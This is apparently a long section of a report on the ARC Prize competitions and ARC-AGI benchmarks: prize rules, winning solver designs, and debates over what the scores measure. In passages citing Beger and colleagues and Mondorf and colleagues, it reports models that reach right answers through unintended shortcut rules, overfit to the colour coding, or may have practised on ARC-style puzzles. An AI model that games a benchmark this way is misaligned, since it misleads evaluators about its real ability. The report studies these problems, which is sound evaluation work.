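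The prize amounts seem well chosen. First place in the final competition paid $40,000 and second place paid $15,000, so a leader who published in June and then fell to second lost $25,000, the same amount the June milestone had paid. Tufa Labs won the June milestone and still won the final competition. A team far ahead of the others might have hesitated to publish if it thought the $700,000 grand prize was within reach, but no team was close to 100%.

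### Offline, on a small machine, with the code published

The prize rules ban internet access, which excludes GPT, Claude and Gemini. The ban also keeps the private tasks secret, because a program with a connection could send them to its author.

A company could get round the ban by submitting the model itself, but ARC Prize requires entrants to release their own code and methods under terms such as CC0 or MIT-0, which let anyone reuse the work, even commercially and without credit. Third-party software in an entry needs only an ordinary open-source licence. A company is unlikely to give away its best model for $700,000. Entrants do build on smaller models that companies have already published, such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen.

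The computing limit would rule out the largest models anyway. In 2024 entrants had one older graphics processor, a P100, for up to 12 hours. ARC Prize doubled the computing power in 2025 and valued it at about $50 per run. That is about 21 cents for each of the 240 hidden tasks, close to the 20 cents that Chollet and colleagues report for the winner. The 2025 grand prize also capped the cost at about $2.50 per task, but nobody within the $50 limit could have spent that much. By comparison, every official GPT-6 Astra run on the 55 semi-private games cost more than $17,000.

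A strict computing limit rewards people who are good at making models smaller. Frieder used a model with 176 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned. At the usual 16 bits each, they would fill 352 gigabytes, but the four graphics processors available for ARC-AGI-2 have 96 gigabytes in total. Frieder removed parts of the model and stored much of the rest in about three bits per number. This engineering is useful to anyone who wants to run a good model cheaply, but it has little to do with finding the rule of an unfamiliar puzzle.

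The Foundation requires publication because it wants progress towards AGI to be available to all researchers. In 2024 MindsAI, which had shared first place in the 2023 ARCathon, reached 55.5%, the highest score of the competition. It couldn't win a prize because it didn't publish its solution, as the paper *ARC-AGI-2* explains. First place and $25,000 went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. This is why accounts of the 2024 competition give two different top scores.

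In 2025 the Foundation began requiring teams to publish before they saw their official private scores. Until then, a team could see its score and then decide whether keeping its method secret was worth more than the prize. The change helps only partly, because a leading team can still guess its private score from the semi-private score it sees during the competition. MindsAI published in 2025 and won third place and $5,000.

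### Whether the money drew out new ideas

The Foundation launched the prize in 2024 to test whether AGI needed new ideas, and it has some evidence that people responded. After the first year, ARC Prize said it knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had shifted their priorities to ARC-AGI, and had heard of new efforts inside several large companies. Paper submissions rose from 47 in 2024 to 90 in 2025 and 708 in 2026, or from about three per hundred teams to eight. (Faisal wrongly gives 90 as the 2024 figure.) More papers don't necessarily mean more ideas, because the 2026 paper prizes were six times as large as those originally offered in 2025, and language models had made papers quicker to write.

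Later entrants' use of the published work is better evidence. The 2025 winner, NVARC, combined an improved version of the ARChitects' published 2024 method with components based on Jolicoeur-Martineau's tiny network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a solver with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public evaluation tasks for a small fraction of a cent per task. It finished all 240 hidden tasks in less than five minutes, so Case and Danger used the remaining time to run NVARC's published solver, and the two solvers together scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. Case and Danger released their code under CC0. Both combinations would have been harder to build without the publication rule.

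The same examples also support the sceptics, since a winner that joins two published methods is combining known ideas. Frieder, who had a top-ranked entry in 2026, concluded that the best results come from many complementary choices rather than any one component. Some entries reused even more existing work. In the first milestone round, according to ARC Prize, the second- and third-placed teams started from the same official template and used the same Google model, Gemma-4-31B. The third-placed team had written extra code for comparing candidate moves, but its best run had all of it switched off.

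Other critics say that ARC attracts systems that are good at ARC and little else. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports one such objection to Poetiq, the company whose software raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2. Poetiq replied that its puzzle solver was specialised but that the system behind it was designed for general use. The objection is a fair worry about the benchmark but a weak argument against the prizes, because Poetiq's result relied on a commercial model accessed over the internet and so couldn't have won any of the prize money. Even without the prizes, companies would have reason to tune systems this way for prestige and marketing.

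A more serious doubt is whether the prizes caused much of the improvement. Tufa Labs said that its gains in the first milestone round came from better base models and from letting the model see images of the game, and that hand-built tools made it perform worse. Other companies had trained those base models at their own expense. Nobody reached 85% in 2024 or 2025, and then four teams did so in the same year. This suggests that they benefited from something they all had access to, most likely stronger open models and each other's published methods. If the large prize had drawn out a brilliant idea, one team would more likely have pulled ahead of the rest.

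There are counterexamples. Faisal reports a 2026 score of 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 by a network with only 76 million parameters, which did not build on any existing model. That is higher than the previous year's winning score. The model is over 2,000 times smaller than Frieder's. Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place among the 2026 papers for giving a model a complete record of its game and letting it search that record with code. Tufa's June entry also had its model write and run code, and ARC Prize compared it to the Duke harness, so work of this kind was already spreading before the paper award.

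The clearest effect of the prize money has been to get methods published. Every winner since 2024 has released working code, and one team that kept its method secret one year published the next. It is much harder to tell whether the money produced new ideas, because many of these researchers might have worked on the same methods anyway. The paper awards are the most likely to have done so, since they pay for work that scores don't measure. The shift of $275,000 from scores to write-ups in 2026 therefore looks like an improvement, even though the same person seems to have won prizes for both.

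The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 still goes to the first eligible agent to score 100%. If several teams qualify in the same year, as happened with ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation will again have to decide what "first" means.

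## How the winning entries worked, 2020 to 2026

The program that won the 2020 competition searched through sequences of hand-written grid operations, without a neural network or any learning from data. Its author, Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed as icecuber, wrote more than a hundred small operations, such as mirroring a grid, filling the holes in a shape or cropping to one object. For each puzzle, the program applied every operation to the example inputs, then to the results, and repeated this for a few rounds. When two sequences produced the same grids, it kept only one. It then picked the sequences that best matched the example outputs and ran them on the test grid. It solved about 20% of the private tasks.

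The falling-cells puzzle from the first section shows how such a program gets stuck. Suppose its library has an operation that drops every coloured cell as far as it will go. That reproduces the first example, but in the second it also drops the grey cell, which should stay put, so the search rejects it. A longer sequence might remove the grey cell, drop everything else and put the grey cell back, but then the red cell falls to the bottom row, underneath the grey cell, when it should rest on top. The program needs an operation for dropping things onto obstacles, which its author must have thought to include before the competition.

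Even then, an operation that stops cells only at grey obstacles reproduces both examples but fails the test, where green must land on blue. Nothing in the search favours an operation that stops them at any coloured cell, but a solver with more than one attempt can submit both answers.

A search that accepts only perfect matches also treats a nearly correct program the same as a bad one. Case and Danger's 2026 solver, which scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2 without a neural network, instead rates each program by how few errors it makes and how short it is, then keeps the better ones and produces variations of them. A program that gets most cells right can therefore develop into one that gets them all right. Hand-written detectors based on Core Knowledge guide the search.

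### Training on each puzzle's own examples

During the 2024 competition, the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize, and the leading teams used language models. The ARChitects won with 53.5% by using test-time training, which means training the model again on each test puzzle's solved examples. NVARC, the 2025 winner, kept this design. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) documents NVARC's version step by step. NVARC's system would process the falling-cells puzzle as follows.

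The solver makes 128 altered copies of the solved examples by combining the eight ways to rotate and mirror a grid with 16 ways of swapping its colours. In some copies the cells fall sideways, and in others the cell that never moves is purple. Each copy changes its inputs and outputs in the same way, so one rule still connects them. The model then trains briefly on predicting the outputs. This training changes only a set of add-on weights, which the solver resets before the next puzzle.

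The model then writes the answer to the test grid one cell at a time, giving each possible colour a probability. The solver keeps extending every partial grid whose cells have a combined probability above 20%, so one pass can produce at most four complete grids. It makes 16 passes, rotating or recolouring the puzzle differently for each, and undoes the change afterwards.

Finally, the solver ranks the grids by how often each one turned up, minus a penalty for low probability under the model when the task is presented in eight new ways. In a made-up example, the correct grid turns up 13 times with a penalty of 0.4 and scores 12.6, while a grid missing the blue cell turns up six times with a penalty of 1.6 and scores 4.4. The solver submits both.

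This method doesn't use a library of operations, so it can't fail because the right one is missing. The model has trained on many grids in which objects rest on other objects, so it will probably stack green on blue even though neither example shows it. But it never states a rule that could be checked against the examples. If the model puts a cell one row too high, the only safeguard is that it may give the mistake a lower probability when the puzzle is rotated.

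In Nguyen and Trinh's experiments, NVARC's released model averaged 28.96% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. It scored 10.42% without the retraining and the search, when another model chose among its answers. The experiment removed both steps at once, so it can't show which matters more. Both are slow: a task took between 517 and 1,371 seconds on one graphics processor, and the competition's four processors together provide an average of 720 seconds of processor time for each of the 240 hidden tasks.

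Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 system had GPT-4o write programs and could check them against the examples, which a retrained grid model cannot do with its rules. A program can still pass that check for the wrong reason. When Nguyen and Trinh had a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, write programs for the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, 98 programs reproduced every example, but only 76 of those gave the right answer to the test. The other 22 failed in the same way as a program that checks only for grey obstacles in the falling-cells puzzle.

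*Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, by Li and colleagues, won first place in the 2024 ARC Prize paper awards. They trained one model to write programs and another to write the output grid directly, and found that the two solved different puzzles. The program-writing model did better when a puzzle's rule needed exact steps, and the direct model did better when the rule depended on a looser visual impression. Many later entries used both methods.

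### NVARC's hundred thousand puzzles

ARC has only about a thousand public training puzzles, so NVARC, the team of NVIDIA researchers Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget, made its own. Language models wrote most of the puzzles in its training set, along with the code that generated the grids. The full set had 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them synthetic, and NVARC rotated and recoloured them to produce 3.26 million training samples. The team started with Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters, and cut its vocabulary to 16 symbols, enough for the ten colours and some punctuation.

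NVARC scored 24.03% on the private set, at about 20 cents per task, and 27.64% on the hidden tasks used for the public leaderboard. The runners-up scored much lower.

| Place in 2025 | Team | Score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NVARC | 24.03% | Synthetic puzzles, then training on each test puzzle |
| 2 | The ARChitects | 16.53% | A model that revises the whole grid over several passes |
| 3 | MindsAI | 12.64% | Training on each test puzzle, with many altered copies |
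| 4 | Lonnie | 6.67% | – |
| 5 | G. Barbadillo | 6.53% | – |

Chollet and colleagues describe the ARChitects' 2025 entry as a large improvement on the previous year's winning system. It replaced a model that wrote grids cell by cell with a diffusion model. The new model starts with the output masked and fills in cells in any order, so an early mistake no longer forces later cells to be wrong.

Training on more synthetic puzzles doesn't always improve scores on real ones. Nguyen and Trinh generated 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 rules, checking that each rule behaved differently from the others and that simple shortcuts could not solve the puzzles. Training NVARC's model on them produced a score of 28.61%, no better than the original. Further training on 1,920 records of real ARC tasks raised the average to 31.72%, and better use of the four processors raised it to 33.06%. Training on another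 36,000 generated puzzles raised the model's score on new puzzles from the same generator from 14 to 148 out of 240, but its score on real puzzles went from 9 to 8 out of 47.

The generated puzzles were probably too unlike real ones. In the large set, only 10% of outputs had the same dimensions as their inputs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation tasks, and every input included a colour key in the same format. Training on synthetic puzzles evidently helps with real ones only when the synthetic puzzles vary in the same ways. A company trying to cover ARC by training on invented puzzles would face the same difficulty, though it would have far more computing power and better models to write the puzzles.

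### Revising an answer again and again

A refinement loop proposes a solution, checks it against some feedback and revises it. Poetiq's software, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 at the end of 2025, is a clear example. According to The Decoder, it prompts the model to write a program for the puzzle, runs the program, checks the result and has the model fix the errors. It then combines several independent runs. In SOAR, the runner-up for the 2025 paper prize, Julien Pourcel and colleagues also used the loop to train an open model on the record of its own searches for programs. The model then solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize.

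Refinement can also happen inside a network. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the startup Sapient Intelligence published in mid-2025, has only 27 million parameters. Sapient credited its results to a brain-inspired design with a slow planning part and a fast computing part. The ARC Prize Foundation tested that explanation by changing one component at a time and found that an ordinary network of the same size did about as well. Much more of the score came from an outer loop that fed the network's answer back to it for several rounds of correction. Most of the benefit came from using the loop during training. About 300 altered copies of each puzzle also worked nearly as well as the original 1,000.

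Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) kept the loop but dropped the hierarchy. It uses a single network of about 7 million parameters, which keeps a draft answer and a separate scratch state. In each round it updates the scratch state from the puzzle and the draft, then rewrites the draft. Training penalises errors left after each round, so the network learns to improve a wrong grid as well as produce a right one.

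CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, trains a new network on each puzzle, with no other training data. It looks for the shortest description that can reproduce the puzzle's known grids, then uses that description to produce the missing one. This resembles Chollet's 2019 formula, which also treats a rule as a short program, but CompressARC replaces a quantity that can't be computed with one that a network can approximate.

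In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained an ordinary small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. The model learned a separate tag for each puzzle, so one network could store many rules while sharing what they had in common.

| Network | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, semi-private tasks | 27 million | 32% | 2% |
| TRM | 7 million | About 45% | About 8% |
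| Vakde's transformer, public evaluation tasks | – | 44% | 7% |
| CompressARC | – | 20 to 34% | About 4% |

The scores come from different task sets, so they allow only a rough ranking of the four networks. CompressARC's lower score is for the evaluation puzzles, and its higher score is for the easier training puzzles. All four networks must train on the test puzzles' examples before answering, and nothing they learn applies outside grids. Still, they did far better on ARC-AGI-1 than GPT-4o, which was trained on much of the internet and scored 5%.

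### Offline coding agents

The leading 2026 entries with published methods use coding agents, which are language models that work in a loop with a folder of files and can run the programs they write. On the grid puzzles, Frieder has several agents work independently on the same puzzle. Each writes a program for the puzzle's rule, tests it and corrects it in its own workspace. A refiner then inspects the solutions and revises the proposed answers.

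On the falling-cells puzzle, one agent might write the program that checks only for grey obstacles, which gets both examples right. But the test input has four coloured cells, and this program would output only three because green and blue would land in the same place. A refiner checking the output could detect the missing cell, and another agent's program might already have stacked the green and blue cells. Wind's search had no step to check whether an answer made sense, and NVARC's model had no program to correct.

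Frieder's agents run on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Nguyen and Trinh also used this model, and put 51 billion of the parameters in a lookup table that can stay outside the graphics memory. The rest is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has 512 small sub-networks and uses ten of them for each token. The weights left so little free memory that the system could process only 13 to 19 requests at a time, so Nguyen and Trinh cut each layer from 512 experts to 384 and then to 296. For the first cut, they scored each expert by how strongly the model selected it and how large its output was. For the second, they also counted how often ARC training tasks used each expert, and kept experts that handle program code. Choosing experts by frequency of use alone reduced accuracy. Together with changes to the cache, the cuts let the machine hold 1.96 million tokens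 of working text instead of 0.55 million, and the system scored 56.67%.

Frieder trained the pruned and compressed model to imitate the original. A small companion model, trained on the agents' work, predicted the next few tokens, and the large model checked them in a batch, which is faster than generating them one at a time. Frieder also recorded what the agents did and used the recordings to train the model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The best entry reached 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard.

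Yi-Chia Chen's entry, Fields Model, placed first in the final ranking with 91.25% on the private set, and Tufa Labs came second. Faisal credits the 2026 results to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but almost every entry since 2024 could be described the same way.

### Entries that played the games

Tufa Labs had already won the 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3 with StochasticGoose, the small network that learned which actions tended to change the screen. Dries Smit led its development, and Jack Cole, known from MindsAI, advised. StochasticGoose finished 18 levels, more than any other entry, according to ARC Prize. Predicting that a click will change the screen does not require knowing the click's purpose, which probably helps explain why the network needed so many moves.

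Its successor, The Duck, won the first milestone prize in June 2026 and worked very differently. It ran Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, in a live Python session. The software turned the game's state into Python variables, and the model reasoned about them, ran code, took an action and checked the result. The model could view the board as a picture, as a grid of characters or through a tool that zoomed in on regions. When the conversation grew too long, the software deleted the oldest messages but kept the instructions and recent history, according to ARC Prize.

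The other two milestone winners, Reki and forge, each showed a vision model pictures of the recent boards and asked it for a short plan and the next action. Neither wrote code while playing. Reki also kept a set of reflections that it refreshed about every ten steps, and it stopped clicking on a type of object after repeated clicks had changed nothing.

Frieder's game system saves what it learns in files, which survive when the conversation has to restart. An agent tries a few actions at a time to test an idea about the rules, then records which rules it has confirmed, which it has ruled out and any script worth reusing. The system doesn't train its weights on the test games, so it learns during a game only through these files and the conversation. After six of its nine hours, one of Frieder's two selected submissions switched to weights improved by reinforcement learning. The better of the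 two scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Tufa Labs won the competition with a private score of 72.56%, which can't be compared with Frieder's public score to tell which system was stronger.

An agent that relies on notes, as GPT-6 Astra does under the Standard harness, has to choose what to write down before it knows what will matter. The paper that won first prize in 2026 removes that decision by keeping a searchable record of the game, which closely matches the one *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes. After every action, the software adds an entry to a text file with the action's number, the level, the score, the agent's plan and the full resulting board. The agent reads the file only through search commands and Python.

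On level 2 of ls20, an agent in the *Schema* experiments ran out of energy after returning to a refuelling place that worked only once. Suppose an agent first refuelled there 60 moves ago, when it had no reason to think the place would stop working. In a system like The Duck's, the message about that visit may be gone unless the model saved something about it. Reki's reflections might mention refuelling without the location. With a full log, the agent doesn't need to have known at the time that the visit was important. It can search for every point where the energy rose, find its position at each one, and check whether a second visit to the same place ever worked.

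Fox and colleagues tested the log against the same coding agent without it, allowing at most 500 actions per game. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% on the public games with the log and 24.0% without, and across three commercial models the log was worth 18 points on average. How the agent could search mattered a great deal:

| What GPT-5.5 could do with the log | Score |
|---|---|
| Read files | 23.1% |
| Also search for text patterns | 27.2% |
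| Also run Python | 38.3% |
| Also write and edit files | 41.2% |

An agent that could only read the log did no better than an agent that had all the tools but no log. Deleting the agent's own notes and scripts after every call lowered its average score by half a point when it had the log and by about four points when it didn't. The log therefore gave the agent most of the benefit that notes do.

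The log helped most in games where the current board doesn't reveal the rules. In m0r0, where the player moves two blocks at once through a maze, the agent with the log wrote its own simulator, searched for routes of more than 50 moves and scored 100% in all five runs. Without the log, it averaged 34.2%. In sb26 and cd82, where the board shows nearly everything, the agent did well with or without the log.

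Agents that use the log are still unreliable. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2%, but its score rose to 60.1% when Fox and colleagues kept the best of five runs on each game. All of these scores are for the public games.

### Better models or better ideas

NVARC's 28.96%, Nguyen and Trinh's results and Frieder's 87.22% all come from the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks under the same hardware and time limits. Together they give a rough idea of what produced the rise from 24% to 91%.

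| Base model | What the entrants did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC's 4-billion model | Ran it as released | 28.96% |
| NVARC's 4-billion model | More training on real puzzles, better scheduling | 33.06% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Two long attempts at each puzzle | 26.81% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Light extra training, a new procedure for using the time | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Pruning and a tool for checking programs | 56.67% |
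| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Frieder's full system | 87.22% |

Another year of work on the 2025 model added about four points. Substituting a stronger model didn't help at first, and Qwen3.8-27B scored lower than NVARC's much smaller model. Qwen generates tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering, and the machine can produce only about 62,000 tokens for each test grid. When the limit cut its reasoning short, its answers were right 8% of the time. Giving it more time per puzzle left many puzzles unanswered, and the score fell to 18.89%.

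Most of the 17-point gain that followed came from managing time. Nguyen and Trinh gave every puzzle one long attempt before any got a second, and changed the software so that reaching the limit no longer meant rereading the whole puzzle. The model also wrote a program after each answer, which the entry ran on the examples. The score was 33.61% before that addition and 37.22% after it. The extra training, on 1,036 of the model's own correct solutions, made no measurable difference to single attempts. A later training set that included solutions by other companies' models lowered the score to 29.03%.

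The Foundation measured 42.36% for the same Qwen model with no time limit and no special procedure. Nguyen and Trinh's work therefore mainly got the model to do on a small machine what it could already do on a large one. That ability was new, since DeepSeek-R1, a much larger open reasoning model, had scored 0.3% on ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025.

Frieder's system is harder to interpret. It scored 30 points higher than Nguyen and Trinh's with the same base model, so at least 30 points of its score depended on the entrant's choices. Some of that gain may again be recovered ability, because Frieder also worked hard to fit the model onto the machine, but the agents, the refiner and the reinforcement learning may have added ability the model didn't have. Testing the unpruned model without a time limit would help to separate the two.

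Better open models probably account for more than half of the rise, and entrants' own work probably decided whether a team scored nearer 57% or 87%. Neither would have been enough alone. Frieder's method would not have worked with NVARC's model, which can't write programs. The best evidence for what ideas can do without a stronger language model is the 76-million-parameter network trained from scratch. It scored 35.69%, about eight points above NVARC's 2025 score on the public leaderboard.

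Entrants' results also depended on how developers had trained the models they started from. The Foundation suspects the leading commercial developers of training on ARC-style puzzles. If Alibaba did the same with its Qwen models, part of what looks like general ability is practice on similar puzzles. Before Nguyen and Trinh had trained it, Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the test grids in the public ARC-AGI-2 training tasks, but only about a third of those in the public evaluation tasks in a single attempt. The training tasks are easier and have been online for longer, so the gap doesn't establish whether Alibaba trained on such puzzles.

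Scores on the games depended on both the log and the model. With the same model, adding the log raised scores by an average of 18 points. With the log and the same 500-action limit, Fable 5 scored 82.1%, counting the better of two runs on each game, while GPT-5.5 scored 60.1%, counting the best of five.

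## Whether the scores measure general intelligence

By December 2026 the best models were close to the maximum score on all three versions, although on ARC-AGI-3 they got there only with their makers' own memory features. The Foundation doesn't conclude that any of these models is generally intelligent. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the purpose of the series as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, meaning a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. When GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September, ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but repeated its warning from the launch that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

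On this view, a low score reveals a gap, and a high score means only that the Foundation needs another test to find one. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, contains a blunter version, that a system must solve ARC-AGI-2 to be AGI but solving it isn't enough. Few people would dispute that solving the puzzles isn't enough, but it is less clear that failing them shows a lack of general intelligence. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. The harness turned out to be part of the reason for the low score. The average person also fails at least a third of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and nobody takes this as a sign that average people lack general intelligence.

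### Whether ARC-AGI-1 detected reasoning models

The Foundation's main evidence that its scores are meaningful is the o3 result of December 2024. ARC Prize said a year later that the benchmark had "pinpointed" the arrival of AI reasoning systems, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls it the only benchmark at the time to do so precisely. The scores support much of this claim. Single-pass language models improved on many other tests for five years but barely improved on ARC-AGI-1, while o3-preview scored 75.7%. The newest single-pass models still did poorly in March 2026, so scores seem to depend on a particular way of working and not just on model size.

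Other tests showed the arrival of reasoning models before ARC did. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 did very well on difficult mathematics and programming contests but was barely ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ARC. OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on 300 ARC puzzles, so some of the jump in its ARC score came from practice. ARC did show better than other tests how badly the older models coped with easy but unfamiliar problems.

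The Foundation also says ARC-AGI-2 tracked the improvement that made coding agents useful during 2025. This is weaker evidence, because scores on many other hard tests rose in the same period.

A puzzle test can indicate a person's wider abilities because people who do well on one kind of reasoning test tend to do well on others, but this need not be true of machines. Vakde's small transformer, which can only solve ARC puzzles, scored 44% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, where GPT-4o scored 9%. Vakde points out that every concept needed in the evaluation set also appears in the training set. A comparison between two general-purpose models is more informative if nobody has specially prepared them for the test, but outsiders can't see how much a developer has prepared a model.

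### Right answers from the wrong rules

ARC scores only the finished grid, so a solver that finds the wrong rule but gets the right grid by luck scores the same as one that understood the puzzle. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. Melanie Mitchell, one of the researchers, also reviews the Foundation's testing methods.

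*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), by Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues, introduced ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in the ARC format that were meant to be easy for people. The set covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". It has ten tasks per concept and three test grids per task, for a total of 480 test grids.

OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had to state the rule in words as well as produce the grid. The researchers sorted the rules by hand into those that matched the designers' idea, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that didn't fit. They did the same with rules that people had written for the 2023 study. Four of the researchers independently classified 192 rules, and any two agreed about 85% of the time.

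In one puzzle, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stands for each colour, and delete the first two. That rule fits every example but fails on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the rarest colours and, if there were several, pick the one with the second-lowest number. This gave the right answer, but the colour numbers are arbitrary, and changing them could break the rule.

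The table gives the results with medium reasoning effort and access to the programming language Python.

| Solver | Right grids, puzzle given as numbers | Right grids, puzzle given as a picture | Share of right answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | About 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | About 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | About 19% |
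| People | – | 73.0% | About 7% |

The last column covers puzzles that the models received as numbers and people received as pictures. o3 scored 75.6%, but on these figures it got the right grid for the intended reason on at most 55% of the puzzles.

The 7% figure for humans is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's right answers. In those cases, the person had written nothing or something too vague. If all of those rules were unintended, the human share would be about 26%, almost as high as o3's 27%. That is very unlikely, but the true figure could easily be above 7%. The models also saw numbers while people saw pictures, and a person given rows of digits might well notice patterns in the digits. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this, but reply that they are questioning other people's inference from high scores on rows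 of digits to humanlike abstraction.

A defender of the scores can also say that a rule that fits all the examples is a good answer, and that the puzzle's designer should have chosen better examples. Beger and colleagues don't call such rules incorrect. The rules needn't concern someone who only wants to know if a machine can solve the puzzle, but they should concern someone who wants to know if it will handle the next ten variations, because a rule about colour numbers will usually fail sooner than a rule about objects.

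Accuracy can also understate what a model understands. When o3 saw the puzzles as pictures, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them but drew the right grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often couldn't work out the grid's dimensions from the image.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) used their own program to generate 1,600 new ConceptARC-style puzzles. Each has ten test grids, so a rule that gets one grid right by luck has more chances to fail on another. The best of the open-weight models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right, but no model solved all ten grids on as many as 24% of the puzzles.

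A model that gets 63.5% of grids right would get all ten right about 1% of the time if its mistakes were independent, and 63.5% of the time if it always had either the whole rule or none of it. The actual result lies between these, as expected from a model that often has a rule covering most cases but not all. Simple copying errors would produce the same pattern, and people filling in ten grids would make some of those too.

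Difficulty varied a lot by concept. Qwen3.5-27B got 83% on puzzles about the centre of something and 33% on puzzles about counting. The Tiny Recursive Model, which scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, averaged 7.4% here after the researchers trained it on puzzles they had generated. The training was different, so the result isn't a clean test of transfer, but it doesn't suggest that skill at one collection of grid puzzles carries over easily to another.

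Mondorf and colleagues also compared the patterns of internal activity that different puzzles produce in the models. Puzzles that involve moving objects produced similar patterns, even when their rules and scenes had little in common, and so did puzzles that involve recolouring or removing objects. Puzzles about "inside and outside" did not group together in the same way. So the models form general categories, which partly answers the charge that they rely on surface tricks. But these categories are about what to do to an object, while many of the designers' concepts are about how objects relate.

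These results should not be applied directly to the models of late 2026, because Beger and colleagues tested three models from 2025, with no more than medium effort, on puzzles that had been public for two years. Shortcuts may also matter less near the top of the scale. A rule that fits the examples for the wrong reason often gets the test grid wrong, as Gemini's did. GPT-6.2 misses only about five of the 120 hidden tasks in ARC-AGI-2, so it must nearly always choose rules that hold for at least one more grid. Beger and colleagues' other finding is more worrying for current models. In preliminary experiments, they saw signs that models had overfitted to the standard colour numbering on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which fits the Foundation's evidence that Gemini 3 knew the colour code without being told.

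ARC-AGI-3 makes shortcuts less effective because each level tests the theory a player formed on the previous one. Claude Opus 4.7 won the first level of the game ka59 with a false theory of how it worked, then got stuck on the second. Later levels also count more toward the score.

### Solving puzzles by mass trial

Soon after the o3 result, Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud argued in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that ARC-AGI-1 could not test general intelligence in its existing format. Both work at Lab42, the laboratory that ran the ARC competitions of 2022 and 2023.

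"Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence: OpenAI's o3 Is Not AGI" argues that the puzzles are all of one kind, because every rule combines operations from a small, finite set built on Core Knowledge. Every input also has exactly one right output, so before answering, a solver can test as many rules on the examples as its computing power allows. It can therefore succeed by producing many poor guesses and keeping one that fits. The paper contends that o3 did this at great expense.

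Most problems outside mathematics don't allow trial and error without consequences. Someone who presses the wrong buttons on an unfamiliar coffee machine spoils the drink. A robot could rehearse in a simulation, but only if somebody already knows the situation well enough to simulate it. Pfister and Jud also think the hardest part of many problems is deciding how to describe them, meaning which facts matter and how they are connected. The designer of an ARC puzzle has already made those decisions.

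Their claim that the set of operations is small is hard to reconcile with one of their footnotes. In it, they note that Chollet's list of Core Knowledge leaves out AND, OR and NOT, which several tasks use, and that it is unclear whether ideas derived from the list also count. For example, multiplication can be derived from addition, and division and prime numbers from multiplication. If a solver may need any of these, the set is not obviously small, and the number of combinations grows very quickly.

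The results also suggest that trial alone doesn't get far. Case and Danger's solver, which searches without a neural network, reached 13.33% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2 in 2026, when the best models were above 90%. o3-preview got 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 with six samples per puzzle, and increasing that to 1,024 added only 12 points. Each sample may have contained much trial and error, but a solver that needs so few samples must have a good idea of what to try. Recognising which ideas are worth trying is a large part of what people mean by insight. That ability may also come from practice on similar puzzles, which for the grid puzzles is a better objection than trial and error.

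Pfister and Jud are right that the problem is easier when a solver can freely check its attempts. Frieder's agents, which scored 87.22% on the semi-private tasks, write programs and test them on the examples, which someone who gets only one chance can't do.

In ARC-AGI-3, agents can no longer check most of their guesses without using a move. Instead, they have written programs that imitate the game and tried large numbers of moves in those. Pfister and Jud said this kind of rehearsal in simulation would work only where the conditions are already known. But in these games the model starts with no instructions, works out the rules from its own moves and then writes the simulator itself, which is quite close to the ability they said ARC didn't test. Part of their objection remains, because the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, which makes the games simple enough to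 imitate exactly.

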